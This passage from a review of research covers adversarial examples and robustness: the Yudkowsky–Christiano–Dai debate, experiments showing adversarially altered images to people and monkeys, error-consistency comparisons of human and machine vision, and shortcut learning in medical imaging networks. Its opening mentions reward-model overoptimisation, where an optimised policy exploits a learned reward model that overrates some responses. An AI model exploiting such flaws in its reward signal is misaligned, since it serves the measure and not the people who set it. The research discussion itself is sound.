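In experiments with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they later fall. A fall also requires the reward model to overrate some responses. The theorem also assumes that scores are independent, whereas a real reward model can apply what it learns from one response to similar ones.

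### The debate among writers on AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether better training can remove such errors. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, quotes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that no feasible amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly only takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

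Davis leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment in which images altered to fool robust networks also changed people's answers. But Davis warns that a function that judges actions correctly on almost all natural inputs is unsafe to use as the target of an enormous search.

In a reply, Wei Dai argued that adversarial training treats symptoms by making a network pay less attention to particular features. Adversarial training also requires a list of permitted attacks and the correct label for every altered input. Copying the original label works for small changes to images, but no such rule exists for judging all the situations that a very capable AI system might bring about. Asking people to label each case would be slow, and human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own. Another commenter replied that larger vision models rely more on shape and less on texture,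 as people do. Dai questioned whether size itself was the reason, since researchers had also changed how they train these models.

Later results partly support each side. The gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from more data and computation fit Christiano's view, while the limit that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for scaling alone is closer to Yudkowsky's. Both results are for small changes to familiar kinds of image, whereas Dai's objection concerns searches that aren't restricted in this way.

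## Experiments showing adversarial images to people

If human judgement has adversarial examples, people shown altered pictures should give the wrong answers an attacker wants. Experiments on this bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the changes that fool ordinary networks also sway people slightly. The second is that other changes, which attacks on ordinary networks do not find, sway people strongly. The third is that adversarial examples fool people just as they fool networks, so that a change too small to notice makes people confidently wrong about almost any picture.

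### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues chose conditions that would make a slight influence easy to detect. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small influence can change the error rate. A brief view also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, which probably makes the brain work more like a standard network, where signals only travel forwards.

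The researchers altered the pictures by attacking ten ImageNet networks at once, which makes the attack more likely to transfer. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. The attack could change each colour value by up to 32 brightness steps, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. People could see changes of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object. Two networks not used in the attack classified 57% to 89% of the images as the target class.

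A perturbation of this strength might make any picture harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping preserves the perturbation's strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture, and the flipped perturbations almost never fooled the two test networks. Each participant worked with up to three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage). In 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and pair, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. The average difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes. General loss of image quality therefore cannot explain the errors. However, an upright perturbation might cover the parts of a picture that people need, such as an animal's face, while a flipped one misses them.

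To address that possibility, another condition showed participants, for example, an airplane altered towards "dog" and let them answer only "cat" or "dog". Both answers were wrong, and hiding parts of the airplane gives no reason to prefer one animal to the other. People still chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of answers. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among the slowest third.

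These results support the view that adversarial images slightly influence people in the direction the networks predict, but the changes to the images were not small by the standards of research on networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, convert the 32 steps to an L2 length of 48.7 and note that with an L2 budget above about 20, an attacker can change people's answers simply by pasting another object into the picture.

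### Two versions of one picture

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes of only 2 to 16 brightness steps. Their first experiment is the one from 2018, with the same 38 people, so it is not a replication. In a further analysis of it, they found error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. They also ran a version for cats and dogs with 50 new participants and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones, so the perturbations may have hidden useful parts of some pictures after all.

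The other experiments ran online. In three of them, nearly 400 people each saw two altered versions of one picture side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so people could not choose based on the object itself. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far above 50% their rate of choosing the version favoured by the networks was.

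| Versions of the picture | Excess over 50% | Other possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| A cat altered to raise or lower the networks' score for "cat" | 3 to 5 points | One version may look sharper |
| Another object altered towards "cat", with the perturbation upright or mirrored | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret an odd question differently |

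The comparison of "cat" with "truck" is the most informative because people's choices between the same two images changed with the question, which a difference in sharpness or distortion would not cause. The question can be strange, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but confusion should move the results towards 50%, not towards the networks' answer.

The effect grew with the size of the change and was already detectable at 2 steps. At that size, people in the "cat" or "truck" type of experiment chose the networks' answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were random, with even odds, it determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. People also made few errors when they classified single pictures altered by 16 steps. The perturbations can therefore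 influence a choice between nearly identical images, but they rarely make people misclassify a clear picture.

Adversarial images made using two very different network designs influenced people's judgments. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up, rather than to networks being built like the brain. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account that some of the features an attacker reverses are real properties of the data. The effect also suggests that people use such features a little but rely mostly on others.

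### Guessing a network's label

The evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues, which mean nothing to people but which networks label confidently, led to a dispute about how to measure agreement between people and networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants to "think like a machine" and guess the label that AlexNet had given to each of 48 patterns. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time when the alternative was a random label from the same set. When they chose among all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. In another group, asked only "What is this?", 90% did.

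Those last two figures are shares of participants, not of answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that random guessing gives one match in 48 on average. The method counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. By this measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with AlexNet. In the actual data, people gave the network's label for about 10% of the patterns, where chance is 2%, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns and high for a few, including one that does look like a chain-link fence.

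Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, so chance was 25%. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, and 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels also suited the pattern. For example, AlexNet had labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives that suited it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network gave its own label a probability above 99% with all 1,000 classes available, including these alternatives.

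Agreement was 28.5% when the experimenters chose tempting wrong labels and 74% when most of the wrong labels were easy to reject. The average of 10% among 48 labels is therefore a better measure of overlap. It is five times chance, so people and AlexNet respond to some of the same features, but people disagree with the network about nine patterns in ten. The overlap also depends on how the images are made. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new patterns resembling television static, people matched them to the networks' classes no better than chance.

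Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that their participants probably did not recognise objects in most of the patterns. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, but a classifier must choose a label and cannot express that difference. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. Their results therefore measure people's ability to find a resemblance when given the labels, and provide little evidence about whether small changes to photographs cause mistakes.

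### Changes made with robust networks

Adversarial images affect people much more strongly when the attacker uses an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran projected gradient descent on ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. They showed each resulting image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, to participants who then chose among nine classes, such as dog, frog and crab. The study had 119 participants.

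At an L2 budget of 30, image changes made with an ordinary network had very little effect on people. With changes made using a network trained to resist attacks of length 3, people stopped choosing the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Random noise of the same length hardly affects human recognition, so the direction of a change matters a great deal for people, as it does for networks. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, was also ineffective.

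Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes from one category to another "wormholes", and they also found wormholes from other starting points. The success rate was 55% for miscellaneous internet pictures and 70% for random noise, although the images that started from noise were often unconvincing for some classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks probably differ here because an attack on an adversarially trained network has to alter robust features, many of which people also use.

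These experiments support the claim that some changes strongly influence people, but a budget of 30 is large. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps per value. It is about five times the L2 length of the largest change that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows, and it exceeds the length of 20 above which pasting in an object is enough. The faint mixture of photographs is a weaker comparison than a pasted object because it spreads the change thinly over the whole picture.

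It is also unclear whether the participants made mistakes. The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it does not depend on a hurried glance. If people's answers define the correct label, and most people see a cat in an altered picture of a dog, then "cat" is now the correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues met the same problem with images that fooled their most robust network. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' hurried answers errors because they differed from what people see with unlimited time. The wormholes show that pictures people put in different categories can lie closer together than researchers had assumed.

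### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

Small changes can also have large effects on individual parts of a visual system. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway for recognising objects. They measured the sensitivity of a site as

average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where r(x) is the site's response to image x and σ is the usual variation of its responses across unaltered images. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with units in a network, whose outputs are on a different scale.

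To find harmful changes, the researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to predict each site's responses and attacked that network. They showed the altered images to the monkey, recorded the responses, refitted the network and repeated this over six days. The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the fitted network only approximated them. For changes of length 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth as the approximation improved.

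A change of length 1 alters each value in the image by less than one brightness step on average, and people who tried to detect such changes were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A change slightly longer than 2.5 was typically enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred category. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category.

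However, Guo and colleagues did not ask the monkey to identify anything, and each attack targeted a single site. Recognition depends on many neurons, so a change that strongly affects one may barely alter their combined signal. The researchers suggest that groups of neurons or later brain areas may correct such errors, or that recognition itself may be less robust than people think. The researchers cannot tell from their recordings which explanation is right, but the recordings show that a brain can contain units as sensitive as those of a robust network while the animal's vision appears stable.

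### Images at category boundaries

Experimenters can also generate images that are ambiguous from the start, rather than altering clear ones. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make handwritten digits that lie on the boundary between two classes for a network, or that two networks classify differently. After exclusions, 246 people gave 116,715 answers on 19,943 images. People disagreed about more than half of the images, and for nearly 80% of them at least four answers in five were one of the two digits the researchers intended. Some digits that are ambiguous to networks are therefore ambiguous to people too.

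Wei and colleagues then adjusted networks to predict particular people's answers. In a second study, 18 participants each classified about 500 digits, and the researchers used these networks to generate images on which two given people should disagree. The share of images on which a pair split between the two intended digits rose by only about 3 percentage points. When a pair did split, each person gave the answer intended for them more often, by about 12 percentage points. This is modest evidence that an attacker can exploit differences between individuals. It is not evidence that small changes to clear images cause mistakes, because reading an ambiguous digit as a 3 or a 7 is not a mistake.

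Images on which networks disagree can also show where robust networks differ from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks give different answers. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels. Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images that targeted it, while a person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

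The average of those four figures had to be 50%, because every human answer matches exactly one of the two networks that an image targets, but one network could still have scored well above the others, and none did. A network that drew its category boundaries where people do would have scored about 86%, and the others less. Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to generate the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore gives networks some of the sensitivities that people have, as the wormholes show, but their category boundaries still differ considerably from people's.

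### The unmeasured human worst case

Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so every attack on people in these experiments relies on transfer from a network. The results are therefore lower bounds on human vulnerability. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may have weak spots that go undetected because experimenters cannot easily target them.

Estimating one gradient of an ImageNet-sized picture by querying a person directly would take 301,056 queries, or about a week of answering every two seconds without a break. The answers would be single choices, which contain far less information than the probabilities a network returns. Fitting a network to a person's answers is more practical. The monkey recordings suggest that repeated fitting can make such attacks much stronger, but Wei and colleagues adjusted each network with only about 500 answers before testing the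 images.

Experiments so far have not shown that adversarial examples fool people as they fool networks. An ordinary ImageNet network misclassifies almost any picture after a well-chosen change of a few brightness steps. In people, a change of 2 steps shifted choices between two nearly identical images by about 2 percentage points. The strong effects on people have come from changes several times larger, which often make the picture look like something else. No experiment has ruled out that a better attack could find small changes that cause people to make serious mistakes.

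## Comparisons of human and machine errors on unfamiliar images

A person and a network can each classify 80% of a set of pictures correctly and still misclassify different ones, so equal accuracy does not show that they recognise objects in the same way. If they relied on the same cues, they would tend to misclassify the same pictures. Researchers therefore compare their errors image by image, mostly on distorted or otherwise unfamiliar pictures, because on clear ones both make too few errors to compare.

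### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between two raters. Each answer counts only as right or wrong. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

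Error consistency compares the observed share, c_obs, with this figure:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the observers err on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that their errors overlap less than expected by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. By chance, they would agree on 68% of the images (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). If they are both right on 70 images and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80%, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. If they never misclassified the same image, they would agree on only 60%, and κ would be −0.25, even though their accuracies would be the same.

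Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, if a network and a person are equally accurate, a κ of 0.375 is what would result if the network copied the person's success or failure on 37.5% of the images and succeeded or failed independently on the rest. When accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1, so a network can get a low score just for being more accurate than people. Suppose the network is right on 95 of 100 images, and all five of its errors are among the person's 20 errors. They agree on 85% of images and would agree on 77% by chance, so κ is only 0.35.

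### Networks trained on one kind of noise

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of image manipulation, including blur, noise and low contrast. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, chair or boat. They were more accurate than the networks on nearly every distortion. As the distortions grew stronger, the networks increasingly favoured a few categories, and one network classified almost every image as a bottle under strong noise.

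The researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, so the network's design did not prevent it from handling distorted pictures. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, even though the two look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image at once reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the kind of noise left out. Guessing gives about 6% accuracy, and a network trained on the omitted noise exceeded 70%.

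Experience with rain, snow and bad light may have helped people, but they had probably never seen many of these exact distortions. Their accuracy shows that one visual system can cope with many distortions without training on each.

### Texture and shape

Networks might fail on distorted pictures because they rely on different properties of an object than people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They built these from pictures and textures that all four tested networks classified correctly. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

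A network may not need to learn shapes to classify ImageNet pictures. One that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0% of them. The researchers made a new training set, Stylized-ImageNet, by giving every picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. On that set, the patch-based network reached only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet chose the shape in 81% of cue-conflict answers and was more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every distortion except blur. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training data and is not built into the network's design.

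Geirhos and colleagues later measured error consistency on the same cue-conflict images and found a κ of 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. Despite the feedback, its κ with people was 0.066, about the same as ResNet-50's, while its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

### Challenges to the texture finding

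*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict test. The added textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more evidence for the texture's class. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape.

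Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 pictures and measured how much accuracy was left. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail while keeping strong edges. Twenty people took part and answered by clicking on words. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

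| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 by 6 grid | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts. The 27.6% result supports this conclusion, because shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact and would barely affect a network that used only texture. However, shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, and the two treatments differed in strength. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Even so, under smoothing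 the basic ResNet-50 lost about ten times as large a share of its accuracy as people did.

One experiment measures which cue prevails when two disagree, while the other measures how well an observer performs without a cue. A network may need the outline of an ear to recognise a cat and still classify a picture as an elephant when elephant skin fills it. The original finding still describes how those four networks resolved a conflict between cues, but it does not show that they ignored shape. Training the same design with modern methods closed much of the gap with people. The subject of the training images also matters, since networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

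### Accuracy catches up and error patterns do not

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa et al., 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, using 85,120 human answers. The models included vision transformers, CLIP, and networks trained on up to 940 million images. The best models matched or beat people on most of the image sets, and larger training sets improved results more than new designs did. Vision transformers and several other newer models classified images by shape rather than texture more often than older networks did, but less often than people did.

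The models still made different errors from people. On twelve of the sets, models that were more accurate on the distorted images did not make errors more like people's. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), a model's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people. The ceiling on κ may explain part of this difference. People were more accurate than the models on those five sets, so a better model came closer to human accuracy and could reach a higher κ. On the other twelve, the best models were already more accurate than people, so any further gain in accuracy lowered the highest κ they could reach.

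Most networks made similar errors, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on similar data learn the same shortcuts. As evidence, they found that two networks of the same design trained on different data agreed less than two networks of different designs trained on the same data.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed these results by repeatedly resampling the answers to see how much each score varied. People agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. But differences between individual models were mostly too small to trust, and each model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking. In simulations with 400 images, the interval around a κ of 0.5 was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and an accuracy of about 75%.

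### Distortions ranked by human difficulty

Averaging over distortions mixes easy images with ones that nobody can recognise, and the settings of different distortions have no common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, replaced those settings with a measure of how hard people find the images. They first converted each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The score of a condition, meaning one type of distortion at one strength, is

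Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images. Suppose people average 90% on undistorted images, a logit of 2.20, and s is 0.3. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 80% then scores −2.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores −7.3, whether it is a blur or a kind of noise.

Xu and colleagues applied this to 65 conditions from the 2021 data, with four people in each. They modelled the scores as a mixture of bell curves and found that four groups fitted best, which they named reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. Here out-of-distribution (OOD) means far from ordinary human performance, not far from a network's training data. The extreme group consisted of exactly the conditions in which people did no better than guessing, so they left it out when they ranked models. The far-OOD group is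 the least distinct, probably because few conditions fall in that range.

The grouping also fits the kinds of mistakes people make. They confused classes in more similar ways across different distortions of comparable difficulty than across different strengths of the same distortion.

For 31 models, the researchers combined error consistency with misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers choose the same wrong class for images they both get wrong, also corrected for chance. The two measures can differ. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed about which pictures were too hard, but not about what the pictures seemed to show. The researchers divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people in the same condition, so if a model's agreement with people is 0.2 and the agreement between people is 0.4, the ratio is 0.5.

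In the near-OOD regime, vision-language models (trained on images with text, as CLIP is) and convolutional networks both agreed with people more than vision transformers did. In the far-OOD regime, vision-language models and vision transformers agreed with people about equally, and both did so more than convolutional networks. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its statistical tests and abstract support the order given here. Vision-language models thus agreed with people most consistently across the two regimes. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, although under mild distortion several came close in which wrong class they chose.

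Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortions leave texture and shape partly intact, so a network that uses texture can still fail on the same images as people, whereas severe distortions destroy the texture it needs. Differences in accuracy may also contribute, because vision transformers were often more accurate than convolutional networks on easy images, and the maximum possible κ is lower for a model that is more accurate than people. Misclassification agreement avoids this problem but is calculated from few images when errors are rare.

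The groups differ in training data as well as design. The convolutional networks were all trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections, so the vision-language models' advantage may come from data rather than language. EfficientNet, one of the nine models counted as vision transformers, is a convolutional network. The study is therefore better evidence that rankings change with difficulty than that any particular design causes human-like errors.

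### How human visual errors arise

Some human errors come from rules that work well in ordinary scenes. For example, a grey square looks lighter on a black background than an identical square does on a white one. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) notes that human vision responds to relative differences and contrast, not to the exact intensity of each point. This is useful because lighting changes constantly. If grey paper reflects 40% of the light and white paper 80%, the grey paper reflects half as much as the white under any lamp. In the illusion, the backgrounds differ but the lighting doesn't, so relying on contrast makes identical squares look different.

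Almost everyone sees this illusion, and it persists even when they know the squares are the same shade. Similarly, an adversarial example can transfer between networks and keep its effect however often a network processes it. But people misjudge only the shade in the illusion and still see two squares, whereas an adversarial change makes a network misclassify the object, often with high confidence, even though the cues a person would use to recognize it remain in the image.

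Borji also argues that illusions take great skill to create, whereas a single gradient step produces an adversarial example. This is weak evidence that human vision is safer, because researchers can compute gradients for a network but not for a person. A better argument is that each illusion exploits a particular process, such as motion perception or the grouping of parts, while an attack on an ordinary network works on almost any photograph.

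Other human errors come from a lack of time. In most of these experiments, a pattern of noise replaced the picture after 200 milliseconds. As in the experiments of Elsayed and colleagues, this left little time for feedback between brain areas. A longer look might let people correct themselves, whereas a standard network performs the same fixed calculation however long the picture is shown.

A forced choice among 16 categories does not measure how unsure people were. Burgert and colleagues gave their participants a "not clear" button, but a standard classifier has no such option and can be confidently wrong, as it is on fooling images. In the data that Xu and colleagues analysed, people tended to fail on the same pictures under mild distortion, but their errors became more individual as the distortion grew. The noise in these conditions removes information, and people fill the gap differently,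 whereas an illusion exploits a rule that people share.

### Differences in performance and competence

Performance is what an observer does in a particular test, and competence is what it is able to do. Firestone (2020) applied this distinction from cognitive science to comparisons of humans and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A person who fails to recognise a picture after 200 milliseconds may be able to recognise it with more time, and a network may have learned something that the test gives it no way to show.

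The response options are one source of such differences. An ImageNet network gives probabilities for 1,000 classes, over a hundred of which are dog breeds, and experimenters must convert these probabilities into 16 categories. Suppose the network gives 100 breeds 0.4% each and "oven" 30%. Adding the probabilities within each category, as in the 2018 study of distortions, makes the answer "dog", with 40%. Averaging them, as in the 2020 study of error consistency, makes the answer "oven", even though the network's output is the same.

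The choice of images also affects the comparison. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses one example, the "recognition gap". Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer identify the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the drop for computer vision algorithms on the same images was only 0.14. This suggested that people use features that machines lack. But when other researchers let a network select the images, the network showed a fairly large drop and people a small one. Images chosen at the point where one observer fails tend to show a sharp drop for that observer.

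A network trains on a finite collection of images, whereas people learn from a lifetime of moving scenes, and no one can list which distortions a person has seen. Human eyes also see sharply only near the centre of gaze, so researchers show small pictures there. These differences weaken an inference that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann draw from error consistency. They hold that two observers with the same strategy must make similar errors, though similar errors do not prove the same strategy. This is sound when both observers work under the same conditions, but if one has less time or a blurrier image, the same strategy could produce different errors.

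The people in these experiments saw each image only briefly, and the best models already beat them on most of the distortions while failing on different images. Giving people more time would directly test how much the brief viewing contributes to the gap between human and machine errors. Some of the gap might disappear, but viewing time is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Training networks to be more like people

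If human-like perception makes vision robust, training a network to resemble people should reduce its errors on unfamiliar images. The results so far depend on which resemblance the training increases. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised both the preference for shape and the accuracy on distorted images, but Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which the painted styles seemed to improve robustness independently of shape preference. In the 2021 comparison, stronger adversarial training always went with a stronger preference for shape, but it made networks worse on random distortions. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with labels from CLIP, whose errors are more like those of people. The network did not become more robust or acquire CLIP's pattern of errors, even when it learned from CLIP's full probabilities.

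Another approach trains a network on people's judgements of similarity. Typically, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out, and training then makes the network's activations for the other two more alike. These judgements contain information that class labels leave out, such as that a cat is more like a dog than a lorry. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, and Xu and colleagues cite it as evidence that alignment with people improves robustness. As the results for CARD-Deck and PLAT showed, a gain on shifted images would not by itself mean resistance to attack.

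## Failures of deployed systems and of Go programs that beat professionals

Benchmarks and attack experiments show that networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but not how often this happens in use or what the consequences are. Hospital data and crash reports provide some of that information, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because several things usually change at once and outsiders seldom know what data a system was trained on. Studying programs that play the board game Go avoids some of these problems. Many professionals and enthusiasts use the program KataGo, and researchers can run it on their own computers and attack it.

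### Pneumonia detectors at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays and tested them on images from other hospitals. The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The screening task was simulated, so no patient's treatment depended on the networks' answers.

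The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

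The networks trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai did clearly worse at the other hospital. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, because the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. In the data, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About nine in ten of the images labeled as pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the images without that label came from NIH. Ranking the pooled test images only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

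The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore mostly the loss of an artificial advantage. The network did at least as well there as within either of its training hospitals, but the pooled test had greatly overstated its performance. When Zech and colleagues set the threshold on each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

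They also trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Removing the token would not have hidden the source, because on average the network could identify it with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image.

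To test whether a network that can recognise the hospital also uses it to diagnose pneumonia, Zech and colleagues selected 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and NIH. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on new pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images but was only 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut also made it worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

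The differences between these hospitals go beyond covariate shift. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two hospitals. Similar X-rays could therefore have different labels at different hospitals.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove such shortcuts either. Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers on its wards and in its emergency department. A network told the two departments' portable X-rays apart without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

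COVID-19 detectors had a similar problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks whose training images with and without the disease came from different collections, so a network could give the right answer just by recognising the collection. The networks were accurate on new images from the same collections but much less accurate on images from other hospitals.

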